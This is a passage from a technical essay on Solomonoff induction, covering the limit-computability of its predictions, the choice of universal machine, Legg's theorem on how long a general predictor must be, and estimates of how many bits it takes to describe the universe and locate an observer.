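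But a prediction is the ratio M(x0)/M(x), and although the approximations to the top and the bottom both rise, the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give x0 a weight of 2 units and x a weight of 4, so the estimate is 0.5. If the next program to finish prints x and then a 1, with a weight of 1 unit, the estimate drops to 0.4. If the one after that prints x and then a 0, with a weight of 3, the estimate rises to 5/8. The estimates eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare the calculation to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any point to get a preliminary answer of unknown accuracy.

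They also proved that the predictions are no better than limit-computable, meaning that no program can approximate them from below. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike replaced their proof with what he called a "much simpler and more elegant" one by Sterkenburg, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. Feed it longer and longer runs of 1s until some approximation shows that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and M learns it.
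2. Write down that run, and then a 0.
3. Look for a further run of 1s after which the probability of another 1 is again above one half. Write it down, follow it with a 0, and carry on in this way forever.

The result is a computable sequence, so M's probability for the correct next bit should tend to 1. But the sequence contains infinitely many of those 0s, and M gives each of them a probability below one half. The proof needs approximation from below because a rising estimate that has passed one half stays above it. An estimate that is only known to settle eventually could pass one half and later fall back below it.

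Other treatments of the missing probability don't help. With Solomonoff's rescaling, even the probabilities of whole strings are only limit-computable. Counting only the programs that print forever requires establishing that a program will never stop printing. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines the result isn't even limit-computable.

Widening the class of rivals to all limit-computable predictors does not help either. A computer with an imaginary device that answers halting questions could compute any of these predictors, and could therefore build that predictor's diagonal sequence. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens with every stronger device in the standard hierarchy. Levin's class of semimeasures contains a universal member, but no comparable class of predictors does.

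### Is it a gold standard?

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, his name for M, could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Nobody can reach this standard, but people can design methods that get closer to it. The usual approach is to limit how long the programs are and how many steps they run, and to raise both limits as computers improve. With no limits, this approach gives M. Solomonoff also held that uncomputability is not a weakness specific to M, since Putnam's argument shows that any method with such a guarantee must be uncomputable.

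Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical answer to the problem of learning is useless if no ordinary computer can approach it. They therefore require an ideal to be at least limit-computable, which M is.

Sterkenburg doubts that passing it is worth much. Someone who uses M to make real predictions has to stop the calculation in each round. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on some diagonal sequence. If no program could make that decision, M could never be used in practice.

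He also objects that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to M. For any such predictor, even one that predicts 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the data, someone can design a universal machine on which it is the only program that runs within the chosen limits on length and time. As the limits rise, other programs run too, and the method approaches that machine's version of M. So calling a learning method an approximation to Solomonoff induction, as some researchers now do with neural networks, does not yet distinguish it from any other method. And no approximation, however close, has the guarantee that made M attractive.

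The case for approximation is stronger once someone has fixed the machine and the limits. The resulting predictor is still a Bayesian mixture, so the usual regret bound holds for every hypothesis it includes. Raising the limits adds more hypotheses, and the bound then covers those too. Sterkenburg objects that this amounts to advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather have researchers examine the assumptions that their methods inevitably contain. The theory gives little help in deciding which hypotheses to include first when computing time is short.

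### Which universal machine?

Even someone who could compute M would face the problem of choosing a machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what comes next after a run of zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program for an endless run of 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s. On a machine he calls "gruesome", the program for ten 0s followed by 1s is the shorter one.

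In an example with invented numbers, machine B is a copy of machine A with two of its programs swapped, and we ignore all other programs.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "0 forever" | 5 bits | 20 bits |
| Length of "ten 0s, then 1s forever" | 20 bits | 5 bits |
| Probability of a 0 after ten 0s | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

Both machines are universal, and all the theory's guarantees apply to both predictors. Yet after the same ten bits, each predictor assigns a probability close to zero to what the other predicts.

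The word "gruesome" alludes to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. Calling "green" the simpler word doesn't settle which prediction to make, because in a language with "grue" as a basic term, "green" has the longer definition. *Solomonoff induction* has the same problem, because how simple a hypothesis is depends on the programming language. The online post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists among its puzzles whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective.

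#### The differences wash out

The standard reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. If the eleventh bit is a 0, the predictor on machine B incurs about 15 bits of log loss, drops its leading hypothesis and agrees with machine A from then on. Leike points out that, on any computable sequence, switching machines changes the bound on the number of wrong guesses only by a constant, the length of a translator. Neth gives a more general result for the rescaled priors. Any two of them dominate each other so, by a classic theorem of Bayesian statistics, their predictions converge with probability one.

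This reply concerns the long run, so it gives no reason to expect a green emerald tomorrow if the number of emeralds seen so far is small compared with the length of the translator.

#### Background knowledge as earlier data

Defenders can answer that a scientist who looks at a short new sequence x, say ten bits, has already seen a great deal of other data, b. The scientist should therefore give 0 as the next bit the probability M(bx0)/M(bx), which treats b as the earlier part of one long sequence. If b is billions of bits long and the translator a few thousand, most of the difference between the predictions of reasonable machines should have disappeared before x begins.

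This is a good answer to machines whose oddities would have shown up in b. It is less good against grue, because "the familiar laws until tonight, and different ones afterwards" fits all of b exactly as well as "the familiar laws" does. If a machine has a short code for that change, the past data don't reduce the advantage this gives it. The damage is limited because no machine can have a short code for a change on every night. With a translator of c bits, the bound on wrong guesses rises by only c. A defender can therefore say that even a machine that favors grue will wrongly predict a change only a bounded number of times, but the theory doesn't guarantee that those errors are already over.

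#### The search for a natural machine

It would be better to have a reason for preferring machine A. Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that he had long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and had looked for an objective way to choose one. Kolmogorov hoped that the reasonable machines would differ little.

In 2010, Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt to remove the dependence on a choice of machine. He imagined universal machines emulating one another at random, with a switch from one machine to another being more likely when the program that translates between them is short. If this process settled into a steady state, the share of time spent on each machine would measure how natural it is, with no need to pick a starting machine. But he found that the process has no steady state. According to Sterkenburg, Müller concluded that "there is no way to get completely rid of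 machine-dependence", in his approach or in any similar one.

Hutter suggested a more modest test, that an acceptable machine should have a short translator on some reference machine. One could also require a short translator in the other direction. This would exclude machines that have tiny programs for very complicated things, but Leike observes that it only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a reference machine.

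Solomonoff eventually stopped looking for a prior that everyone must share. In his later work, he treated the choice of machine as the way a user puts in prior information, much as other Bayesians choose a prior. This fits the result of Wood and colleagues that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing weights for the hypotheses.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders have an answer to each of the two main complaints. They reply that M, though uncomputable, has computable approximations, and that the differences due to the choice of machine disappear as data accumulate. Neth argues that they can't give both answers at once, because the differences between computable approximations need not disappear.

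His argument starts from Putnam's. Any computable predictor p gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence D, because it gives each successive bit of D a probability of at most one half. Another computable predictor p′ fails on a different sequence and may give D a positive probability. If it does, and the data follow D, p′ learns a sequence that p never will.

Two predictors can continue to disagree no matter how much data they share. One example is Laplace's rule and a mixture that gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to "repeat 01". On the sequence 010101…, the mixture soon gives each correct bit a probability near 1, while Laplace's rule stays close to one half forever.

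The disagreement can become as large as possible. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. Suppose one predictor gives positive probability to something that another considers impossible. The first predictor must then also give positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement, where one is nearly certain that some event will happen and the other is nearly certain that it won't.

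The approximations could differ because they start from different machines, or because they cut off the calculation differently on the same machine. So even if we found a uniquely natural machine, we would still have to choose how to cut off the calculation. If we required all acceptable approximations to agree on what is impossible, they would converge again. But they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

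One reply to the dilemma is that M really is my prior and the approximations are only tools for working out what I believe, just as a calculator's rounded answer is a tool for finding a square root. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma if anyone could have M as a prior. He doubts that anyone can, since it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

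The dilemma is less damaging in practice than it may sound. If two approximations both include the source of the data among their hypotheses, both will converge to its probabilities and so to each other. They can disagree indefinitely only if at least one of them leaves the source out. But this concedes Neth's main point that agreement depends on shared assumptions beyond computability. Subjective Bayesians can accept that, since they never expected a prior to be free of assumptions.

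### Does it justify Occam's razor?

Writers on the theory often suggest that it shows why we should prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg's 2018 thesis sets out the argument: Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, because they give shorter programs more weight, and they converge to the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

He thinks the argument is circular. "In essentially every case" means whenever the source belongs to the class of hypotheses that M mixes over. By the equivalence between machines and weights, a Solomonoff predictor is a mixture that gives positive weight to every member of that class. With these descriptions substituted, the argument is that a predictor which assumes a computable source will succeed if the source is computable, and it no longer involves simplicity.

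M's convergence does not depend on its preference for short programs. If we divide the weights of the million shortest programs by a thousand, the new predictor is biased against the simplest hypotheses, but it still dominates every computable source and converges wherever M does. Its regret bounds are about ten bits looser. Sterkenburg adds that feeding the machines flips of a biased coin generates exactly the same family of priors, even though a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. Any predictor also favours "simple" sequences under some code, namely one that gives short descriptions to the sequences the predictor makes likely.

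A defender can reply that universal machines give us more than an arbitrary code. If any algorithm can compress a long string, a universal machine can too, apart from the added length of a translator program. This looks like a measure of simplicity that we would have reason to care about anyway, and its connection to successful prediction would be a real discovery. Sterkenburg leaves some room for this reply. He grants that every valid proof has its conclusion hidden in its premises, and that a proof can still be useful if it turns one assumption into another that is easier to accept. But he considers the case unproven, because the description length of any particular string depends so heavily on the machine.

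A much weaker form of Occam's razor still holds, and it follows from arithmetic alone. The prior probabilities of different hypotheses can't add up to more than one, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a prior of 1/1000 or more. Every prior over all programs must therefore give very little weight to each sufficiently long program. The same arithmetic rules out Carnap's case of a true hypothesis that always has some more probable rival, as long as the true hypothesis has a positive prior and each rival that the data refute is permanently eliminated. But it doesn't determine which hypotheses should come first. The prior on machine B also meets this constraint, with "ten 0s, then 1s forever" near the top.

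## How short can a good predictor be?

Solomonoff's predictor M has a very short definition. But Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a computable predictor must be at least about n bits long if it can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. These two facts seem to conflict, partly because people use "the length of a predictor" to mean three different things: the length of its code, of the hypothesis it arrives at, or of everything it stores after learning.

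### Code, hypothesis and memory

Suppose the data repeat a single random block of a million bits forever. A predictor can learn such sequences by finding the shortest block whose repetition fits all the data so far and predicting that the repetition will continue. Its code might take a few hundred bits, but the hypothesis it reaches takes about a million because it includes the full block. Depending on the implementation, after ten million bits of data it could store the whole history, or just the block and a 24-bit count of how many bits have arrived.

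The hypothesis that a coin is fair takes a few bits to write, but M's formula refers to the whole of x, so a predictor that uses the formula has to store a million bits after a million flips. M's code and those bits together determine all of M's predictions, so the predictor never needs to store any more data. A program that approximates M may keep partial results for billions of candidate programs, but it could always recompute them.

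The regret bound depends on the length of the hypothesis, K(μ), not on the length of the code. M keeps a mixture of hypotheses and never settles on one, which improves its guarantee. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the mixture with a predictor that always uses the single most probable hypothesis. It measures errors by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. If the true source starts with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total expected error is at most about 7, while the bound for the single-hypothesis predictor is about 21,500. In many important cases, the single-hypothesis predictor does much better than its bound.

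### How long is M's code?

A program that approximates M needs a universal machine and a loop that runs all programs in turn and adds up weights.

John Tromp gives an exact length for the universal machine in *Binary Lambda Calculus*. He wrote it in a language he invented in 2004 to make description lengths concrete. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything, including data, is a function. It has three rules: 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in a 0 refers to a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. Tromp's universal machine takes 232 bits, the same as 29 letters of plain text. For comparison, a 167-bit program in the same language prints an endless sequence with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 everywhere else.

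The figure of 232 bits depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which a universal machine takes a single bit, but that length would be uninformative. Tromp's version in C, an ordinary programming language, takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits. He wrote it for the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. In his own language, his interpreter for a minimal language with eight commands takes 829 bits, so switching from that language to his own lengthens a description by at most about 830 bits. Unless someone rigs the language, the universal machine takes between a few hundred and a few thousand bits.

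The loop is also short. The version below adapts a procedure from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a paper on keeping AI systems close to the behaviour of a trusted model.

1. Keep a list of computations on the universal machine. At the start it has one entry, which has read no input.
2. Go through the list again and again, running each computation for one step at a time.
3. When a computation asks for another bit of input, replace it with two copies. One copy reads a 0 and the other reads a 1.
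4. When a computation's output first reaches x, x0 or x1, add 2^(−n) to the tally for that string, where n is the number of bits it has read.
5. On request, divide the tally for x0 by the tally for x and report the result as the probability of a 0.

Because of step 3, the program doesn't have to list all possible inputs in advance. A computation that never reads another bit never splits, and it represents every longer input that begins with the bits it has already read.

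Tromp doesn't give a length for a program of this kind. The program needs an interpreter that can pause after each step, which takes more code than one that runs straight through. Judging by his other programs, a total of one or two thousand bits in his language is a reasonable guess.

#### Describing something that no program outputs

A program that prints the digits of π is a description of π. The loop describes M in a weaker sense, because M's predictions are only limit-computable. The code determines these predictions completely, because its estimates converge to them, but it never outputs a final answer.

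We can turn the loop into a computable predictor by adding a rule for when to stop, such as "after n bits of data, run for 2^(2^n) steps". The rule adds only a few dozen bits to the code, and we could make the number of steps vastly larger without adding many more. But no time limit makes such a short program almost as good as M, because Legg's theorem shows that any such program fails on some sequence whose description is barely longer than the program.

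### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses an undemanding definition of learning. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. There is no limit on the number of earlier errors or on the data, time and memory the predictor uses, but it must always finish computing and give a definite guess for each bit. The description length of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

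**Theorem.** If a computable predictor p learns every sequence of description length up to n, then K(p) is greater than n − c, where the constant c does not depend on p or n.

The proof uses Putnam's diagonal sequence for p, here called ω, in which every bit is the opposite of p's guess. A program for ω needs only p's code and a fixed routine that runs p, flips its guess and appends the flipped bit to the sequence. If the routine takes c bits, the description length of ω is at most K(p) + c. But p learns every sequence of description length up to n, and it doesn't learn ω, so the description length of ω is greater than n. Therefore K(p) + c is greater than n.

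If the routine takes 100 bits, for example, any 1,000-bit predictor will be wrong at every step on some sequence that a program of at most 1,100 bits can generate. To learn to predict every sequence generated by programs of up to a million bits, a predictor needs at least 999,900 bits of code. The same holds for predictors that give probabilities.

The theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to a given length. A short predictor can learn many individual sequences that are far more complex than itself, such as the repeated million-bit block above. Legg's example is a predictor that always guesses 0, which learns any sequence that starts with a random string, however long, and continues with zeros.

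There are also single sequences that only a long predictor can learn. To construct one, Legg combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into a larger one that copies whichever of them has made the fewest errors so far. The predictor being copied is wrong at every step of the combined predictor's diagonal sequence. Since there are only finitely many predictors to copy, each of them makes infinitely many errors and none learns the sequence, even though the sequence's description is only slightly longer than n bits.

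### A predictor that meets the bound

Legg also shows that the theorem is close to the best possible. For every n, some predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits learns every sequence of description length up to n.

Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, and suppose the predictor has h built in. To predict the bit after k bits of data, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then looks for one of those h programs whose output matches the data and guesses the next bit of that output.

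Suppose there are six programs. Two print forever and four eventually stop, so h is 2. Early on, the first two programs to print k + 1 bits may be among the four that will stop later, and the predictor may guess wrongly because of them. Once k exceeds the length of everything those four will ever print, only the two endless programs can reach k + 1 bits, so the predictor always waits for those two. If one of them generates the data, the predictor is right from then on if the other always matches the data, or otherwise once the other has failed to match.

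There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes about n + 1 bits to write, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Nearly all of the predictor's length is h, which is information about which programs stop printing. The predictor needs this information to determine when to stop waiting. The number h contains no information about the data and can't be derived from it.

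### Can anyone prove that a predictor is this powerful?

Legg's construction shows that a suitable predictor exists for every n, but it doesn't give the value of h, and finding that value requires solving a halting problem. He also proves that, for large n, no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove that any particular predictor works.

Given a number n and a consistent system of axioms strong enough for this kind of mathematics, we can write a program that searches all possible proofs in order for one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence of description length up to n. If the program finds such a proof, it outputs that predictor and stops.

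The search program contains the axioms, a routine for checking proofs, and the number n. The axioms and the routine have a fixed length, and n takes a little more than log₂ n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the search program would therefore be a short description of the predictor it found. But by Legg's theorem, that predictor's shortest description has at least about n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

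For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000. Above it, powerful predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular one is powerful. Mathematicians can write down a finite list of candidates, one for each possible value of h, and know that one of them has the right value. They can't combine the candidates by running them all and taking a vote, because a candidate whose h is too large may wait forever for programs that never finish.

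Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extends this conclusion to reinforcement learners, systems that choose actions to obtain rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

### Why a short program can still learn so much

Legg's theorem doesn't apply to M, because M is not computable. It also doesn't rule out a short computable predictor that works on a very wide range of sequences. The sequence that defeats a predictor takes longer to compute than the predictor's guesses, because the program that generates it has to run the predictor for every bit. A predictor with a generous time limit therefore fails only on sequences that are slow to generate.

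Legg makes this precise with a single predictor of fixed length. After n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It discards the programs that don't reproduce the data or haven't printed a next bit. It then takes the first remaining program in a fixed ordering and guesses that program's next bit.

This predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. The description length of the sequence makes no difference. Once n is large enough, that program is on the list and runs within the limit. Each program ahead of it in the ordering either exceeds the limit, eventually prints a wrong bit, or prints the same sequence.

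The limit of 2^n steps, about 2 × 10^90 at n = 300, is already far beyond any practical computation. Legg notes that replacing it with 2^(2^n) or any other computable function would lengthen the code very little. Any sequence that requires a long predictor is therefore, in his words, "practically impossible to compute".

The short predictor needs a lot of running time to achieve its range. After 100 bits of data, its procedure allows for about 6 × 10^60 steps. It may also learn slowly, because it can't try a million-bit program until a million bits of data have arrived. An error may also eliminate only one of the programs it tries before the right one, whereas each of M's errors eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

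#### Length or time

Legg points out that a version of his theorem holds for measures of complexity that count time as well as length, provided that flipping one bit adds little to the complexity. To see why, suppose we limit length and time separately and want a predictor that learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate in at most T steps per bit. The program for the predictor's diagonal sequence is c bits longer than the predictor and takes slightly more time. If the predictor were shorter than n − c bits and always answered in somewhat less than T steps, its diagonal sequence, which it always predicts wrongly, would be one of those it is supposed to learn. So the predictor must either be at least n − c bits long or sometimes take about T steps or more.

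The predictor with the built-in number h has the required length, and the short search program takes the required time. Legg observes that bounding the time for generating sequences but not for predicting them makes learning in the limit trivial, because the search program then solves the whole problem. He suggests that a realistic theory should bound both times and also address how quickly the predictor learns.

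#### Competing with every predictor on a list

*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) gives a broader version of the same reconciliation. It examines whether one computable predictor can do nearly as well as every predictor in some class, on any sequence. The diagonal argument rules this out for the class of all computable predictors, which no program can list exactly.

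A computable predictor can do about as well in the long run as every member of a class, as long as a program can list and run the members and they all finish. One such class is the primitive-recursive predictors, in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins, so the program is certain to stop. The class includes almost every algorithm in practical use, as well as procedures that take 2^(2^n) steps. The paper constructs a computable predictor whose regret per prediction, relative to any one member of the class, tends to zero. By the diagonal argument, this predictor can't be primitive-recursive itself.

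The same method covers all predictors that a fixed, sound system of axioms can prove will always finish. A short program that contains the axioms can search for these proofs and add each predictor to its list when it finds the proof for it. The method leaves out only the computable predictors that always finish but that the axioms can't prove will do so.

### Must capable AI systems be complex and hard to interpret?

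Some writers in online forums have used Legg's theorem to argue that AI systems will inevitably become more complex and harder to interpret as they improve. They take the theorem to mean that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is equally complex.

Legg's theorem supports only a weaker claim than the premise. A predictor of a few hundred bits can learn the sequence that repeats a million-bit block. Legg's lower bound applies to a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given description length, including sequences so slow to generate that no real system will ever encounter them. If we exclude those, the short search program is enough to learn the rest.

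A defender of the argument could reply that the search program is useless in practice because real systems have to answer quickly. This is a better argument, because the tradeoff between length and time does force a predictor to be long when time is limited. But it still assumes that the predictor must learn every sequence that is about as fast to generate as its own guesses, including one designed to make it fail. An AI system can be very capable without meeting that requirement, so the theorem doesn't determine how much code a useful learner needs.

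A simpler reason to expect a *trained* system to be large is that it must store the information it uses to predict. Suppose we freeze a trained predictor so that it can no longer consult its training data, and then have it predict a new string y. If its total log loss on y is L bits, we can reconstruct y from the frozen predictor and about L bits of corrections, so the predictor must hold at least about K(y) − L bits. For example, a system that can recite an encyclopedia with a description length of a hundred million bits must hold roughly that much information, however short the code that trained it. This bound depends on how much there is to know about the world, not on the existence of diagonal sequences.

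Description length doesn't determine how hard something is to understand. A directory of a million random telephone numbers takes tens of millions of bits to describe, but anyone can see how it works. Tromp's universal machine is only 232 bits long, and few people could work out from those bits what it does.

The link between complexity and interpretation has some mathematical support. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a model as a simpler function that approximates it, and measures simplicity by description length. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output for some inputs, because if the two always agreed, the explanation would be a shorter description of the model. He also finds that for models whose output changes at a limited rate, the length of an adequate explanation grows exponentially with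 the number of inputs in the worst case. Some of these models are much easier to explain. For example, a sum of a thousand inputs has a short and exact description.

Rao's theorem does not imply that the disagreements are frequent or important. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. For example, a delivery company's pricing model might have a separate rule for each of a million postcodes, so any complete explanation would be long. But a customer who asks about one parcel needs only the rule for one postcode, which can be short and exact.

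## How many bits does it take to describe the universe?

Estimates run from almost zero bits to infinitely many, mostly because people mean different things by a description of the universe. To account for everything that one camera records, we would have to describe the laws of physics, the universe's initial state, the outcomes of chance events, and the camera's place in the universe. The laws probably take between a thousand and a hundred thousand bits. The initial state may take very few, and the camera's place perhaps a few thousand. The chance outcomes eventually take far more bits than the other three combined, because chance events keep happening.

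All figures for the laws are upper bounds. If a program simulates a universe, the universe's description length is at most the length of that program, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) gives the reason, which is that no program can compute the description length of every number. If a program of L bits could, a slightly longer program could use it to check each number in turn until it found one whose description length was more than L plus a billion bits, and print that number. But the longer program would then describe the number in nearly a billion fewer bits than its shortest description, which is a contradiction.

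### The laws

In his blog post *Our simple little universe*, the physicist Sean Carroll counted the bits in the constants that matter to human life. He listed eleven: the masses of the electron and the two lightest quarks, four constants that govern the strengths of the forces, and four numbers from cosmology, such as the density of dark matter. Only ratios between masses matter, which removes one. At three significant digits each, or about ten bits (2^10 is 1,024), the remaining ten numbers take about a hundred bits. Carroll later added a few bits to each for its order of magnitude, which brings the total to about 150.

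Carroll counts only the settings of a theory he takes as given. He doesn't count the bits needed to say which kinds of particle exist, how they interact, or how many dimensions space has. He also leaves out constants such as the mass of the top quark, which could be considerably different without anyone noticing in daily life. A predictor whose data included the results of particle experiments would need those constants too.

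The number of digits also depends on the data. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the usual rule for theories with adjustable constants. With n observations, each constant is worth stating to about ½ log₂ n bits, because the data can only fix it to within about 1/√n, and further digits wouldn't improve the predictions. That is 10 bits per constant for a million observations and 30 for 10^18. The Standard Model, the current theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, has about twenty unexplained constants, which take about 600 bits at 30 bits each.

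Online discussions often give a figure of 500 bits for the laws of physics. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Complexity and Intelligence*, which answers the claim that a closed system can't improve itself because it can't increase its own description length. Yudkowsky writes that describing the entire universe would take "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" when the laws are written out as equations. He uses the number as a placeholder and gives no derivation, and later in the post he uses 400 bits for an imaginary universe with laws as compact as ours.

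The 500-bit figure is also probably too low. Twenty constants at 15 bits each take 300 bits, which leaves 200 for everything else in physics. Tromp's universal machine alone takes 232 bits, even in a language designed for brevity.

Equations on paper are short partly because the reader already knows what the symbols mean. A program has to define a derivative and include a numerical method that can calculate the solution to any required accuracy. Hutter tried to allow for this. He guessed that the Standard Model and gravity, with their constants, would take one page, the meaning of the symbols a second, and basic mathematics such as the real numbers a third. A working simulation in the programming language C would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He conjectured that the shortest program might be a tenth of that length, or 16,000 bits. He calls these numbers a quick rule-of-thumb guess,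 but they do estimate the length of a program and not just of the equations on paper.

Nobody could write that program today, because physicists have no accepted theory that unites gravity with the Standard Model. Hutter assumes for the sake of argument that the two together form a complete theory, but notes that their combined axioms are probably inconsistent. Aaronson, in *Archive for the ‘Physics for Doofuses’ Category*, adds that whether a computer can simulate each of them is a separate question. A quantum theory of gravity might be harder to simulate than the Standard Model, but it might also be easier, because a bounded region of space seems to have finite entropy.

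A unified theory need not be shorter, either. String theory has more elegant equations than the Standard Model, but Hutter points out that it allows many possible universes, and specifying ours takes roughly as many bits as the elegant equations save. *Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it* (1994) proposes this kind of accounting as a test of new theories. It gives the cautionary example of a model meant to explain the number of spacetime dimensions. That number takes about three bits to state, and the model's assumptions probably take more.

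### Can the whole be simpler than its parts?

The laws describe how the universe changes, but a simulation also needs a starting state. The present state seems to need an infinitely long description, because the position of a single particle in continuous space takes three real numbers, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits without a pattern. Tegmark (1996) argued in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?* that nearly all of this information appears only when we describe one part of the universe, and that the whole may need almost none.

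Strings of bits show how this is possible. A program that prints every string of a billion bits needs only a counter and the number one billion, perhaps a hundred bits in all. A typical string in the set takes about a billion bits to describe. The program will print it eventually, but to pick it out we have to give its position in the list, which is a billion-bit number. Tegmark makes the same comparison between the set of all numbers from 0 to 1, which a short program can generate, and a typical number in that set.

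He thinks the universe is like the full list, for the following reasons:

1. Shortly after the Big Bang, the universe was in a very symmetrical state that a short program could describe.
2. In quantum mechanics, even the simplest such state is a superposition, a combination of many slightly different arrangements of matter. The uncertainty principle forbids matter that is perfectly even and perfectly still, just as it forbids a pencil from balancing on its tip forever.
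3. Gravity amplifies the differences. Regions with slightly more matter attract more, and after billions of years the arrangements differ in the positions of whole planets.
4. If the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, always holds, none of these arrangements ever disappears. The universe is now a superposition of all of them. The Earth forms in one place in some, and a metre further north in others.
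5. Observers constantly interact with their surroundings, and an effect called decoherence then prevents them from perceiving more than one arrangement.

A program for the whole superposition needs only the initial state and the law. It may have to run for a very long time, but that doesn't affect its length. To describe the one arrangement we see, we would also have to specify which alternative we are in at every point where they diverged.

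In Tegmark's example, an experimenter called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down. If the Schrödinger equation always holds, the final state contains a version of her for each of the 2^n possible results. Describing that state takes hardly more bits than describing the original one, but almost every version of her has written down n bits with no pattern.

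The argument depends on the first and fourth steps. Tegmark assumes the simple beginning, and admits that physicists know almost nothing about the earliest moments. If the beginning was complicated, the universe would still look more complicated from inside than it is, but the whole would contain substantial information. The fourth step conflicts with interpretations of quantum mechanics in which a measurement randomly eliminates all but one of the alternatives. Physicists disagree about whether this happens, and Tegmark accepts that his main argument fails if it does, because every spin measurement would then add one bit to the description of the whole universe.

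Angélica has to write down n bits whichever side of the disagreement is right. Those bits record the results of n chance events if the alternatives vanish, or identify one branch among 2^n if they all survive.

### Locating the observer

A very short description of everything can be useless for prediction. Hutter's extreme case, which he calls a theory of nothing, is the string we get by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. A tiny program prints this string, which contains every finite string. If a finite string can record the history of our universe, this one contains that record. But to predict anything with it, we would need to know where in the string we are, and specifying our position takes about as many bits as the record itself.

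Hutter therefore adds a second program to every theory. The first program generates the universe. The second reads the first one's output and extracts what a particular observer sees, so it must specify where the observer is and how the observer's senses or instruments work. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, he prefers the one with the smallest total length.

The same sum explains why astronomers were right to move the Earth from the centre of the universe. In a model centred on the Sun, the second program needs an extra routine to convert the planets' positions into positions as seen from Earth. The model is still better if it saves more bits in describing the planets' motions than the routine adds.

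Hutter estimates that specifying an observer's location takes only 111 bits. Roughly 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if we number them by date of birth, the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33.

This is optimistic, because a simulation of physics outputs the states of particles and fields, and the second program would first have to identify stars and people among them. We could avoid that by giving coordinates. Specifying a point in the visible universe to the nearest millimetre takes about 100 bits in each of three dimensions, and specifying a moment since the Big Bang to the nearest millisecond takes about 70. The total is about 370 bits, still far fewer than Hutter's 16,000 for the laws. The second program must also turn the state of a particular sensor into a stream of bits, and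 nobody seems to have estimated how long that part would be.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks finding the Earth takes about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms. The two estimates are compatible because Hutter's 111 bits specify a place within one history of the universe, while Yudkowsky also counts the bits needed to pick out that history from all the quantum alternatives. Hutter attributes those bits to chance events.

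#### Starting from the observer

Markus Müller, whose search for a natural universal machine failed in 2010, has since tried to predict what an observer will experience without assuming that a universe exists. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) starts from an observer state, a finite string of bits that encodes everything in the observer's memory and current observations. Its only postulate is that algorithmic probability, a version of the Solomonoff prior, determines the chance that an observer in state x will next be in state y. Roughly, the shorter the program needed to produce y when given x, the more likely y is.

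These are chances, not beliefs. An insect that crawls over the edge of a table will probably experience falling, whether or not it can expect to.

Müller proves that an external world with laws will seem to exist, without assuming that one does. In the long run, an observer's experiences will very probably look as though a simple, computable, probabilistic process were producing them. The reason is similar to why M learns a regularity that has held for a long time.

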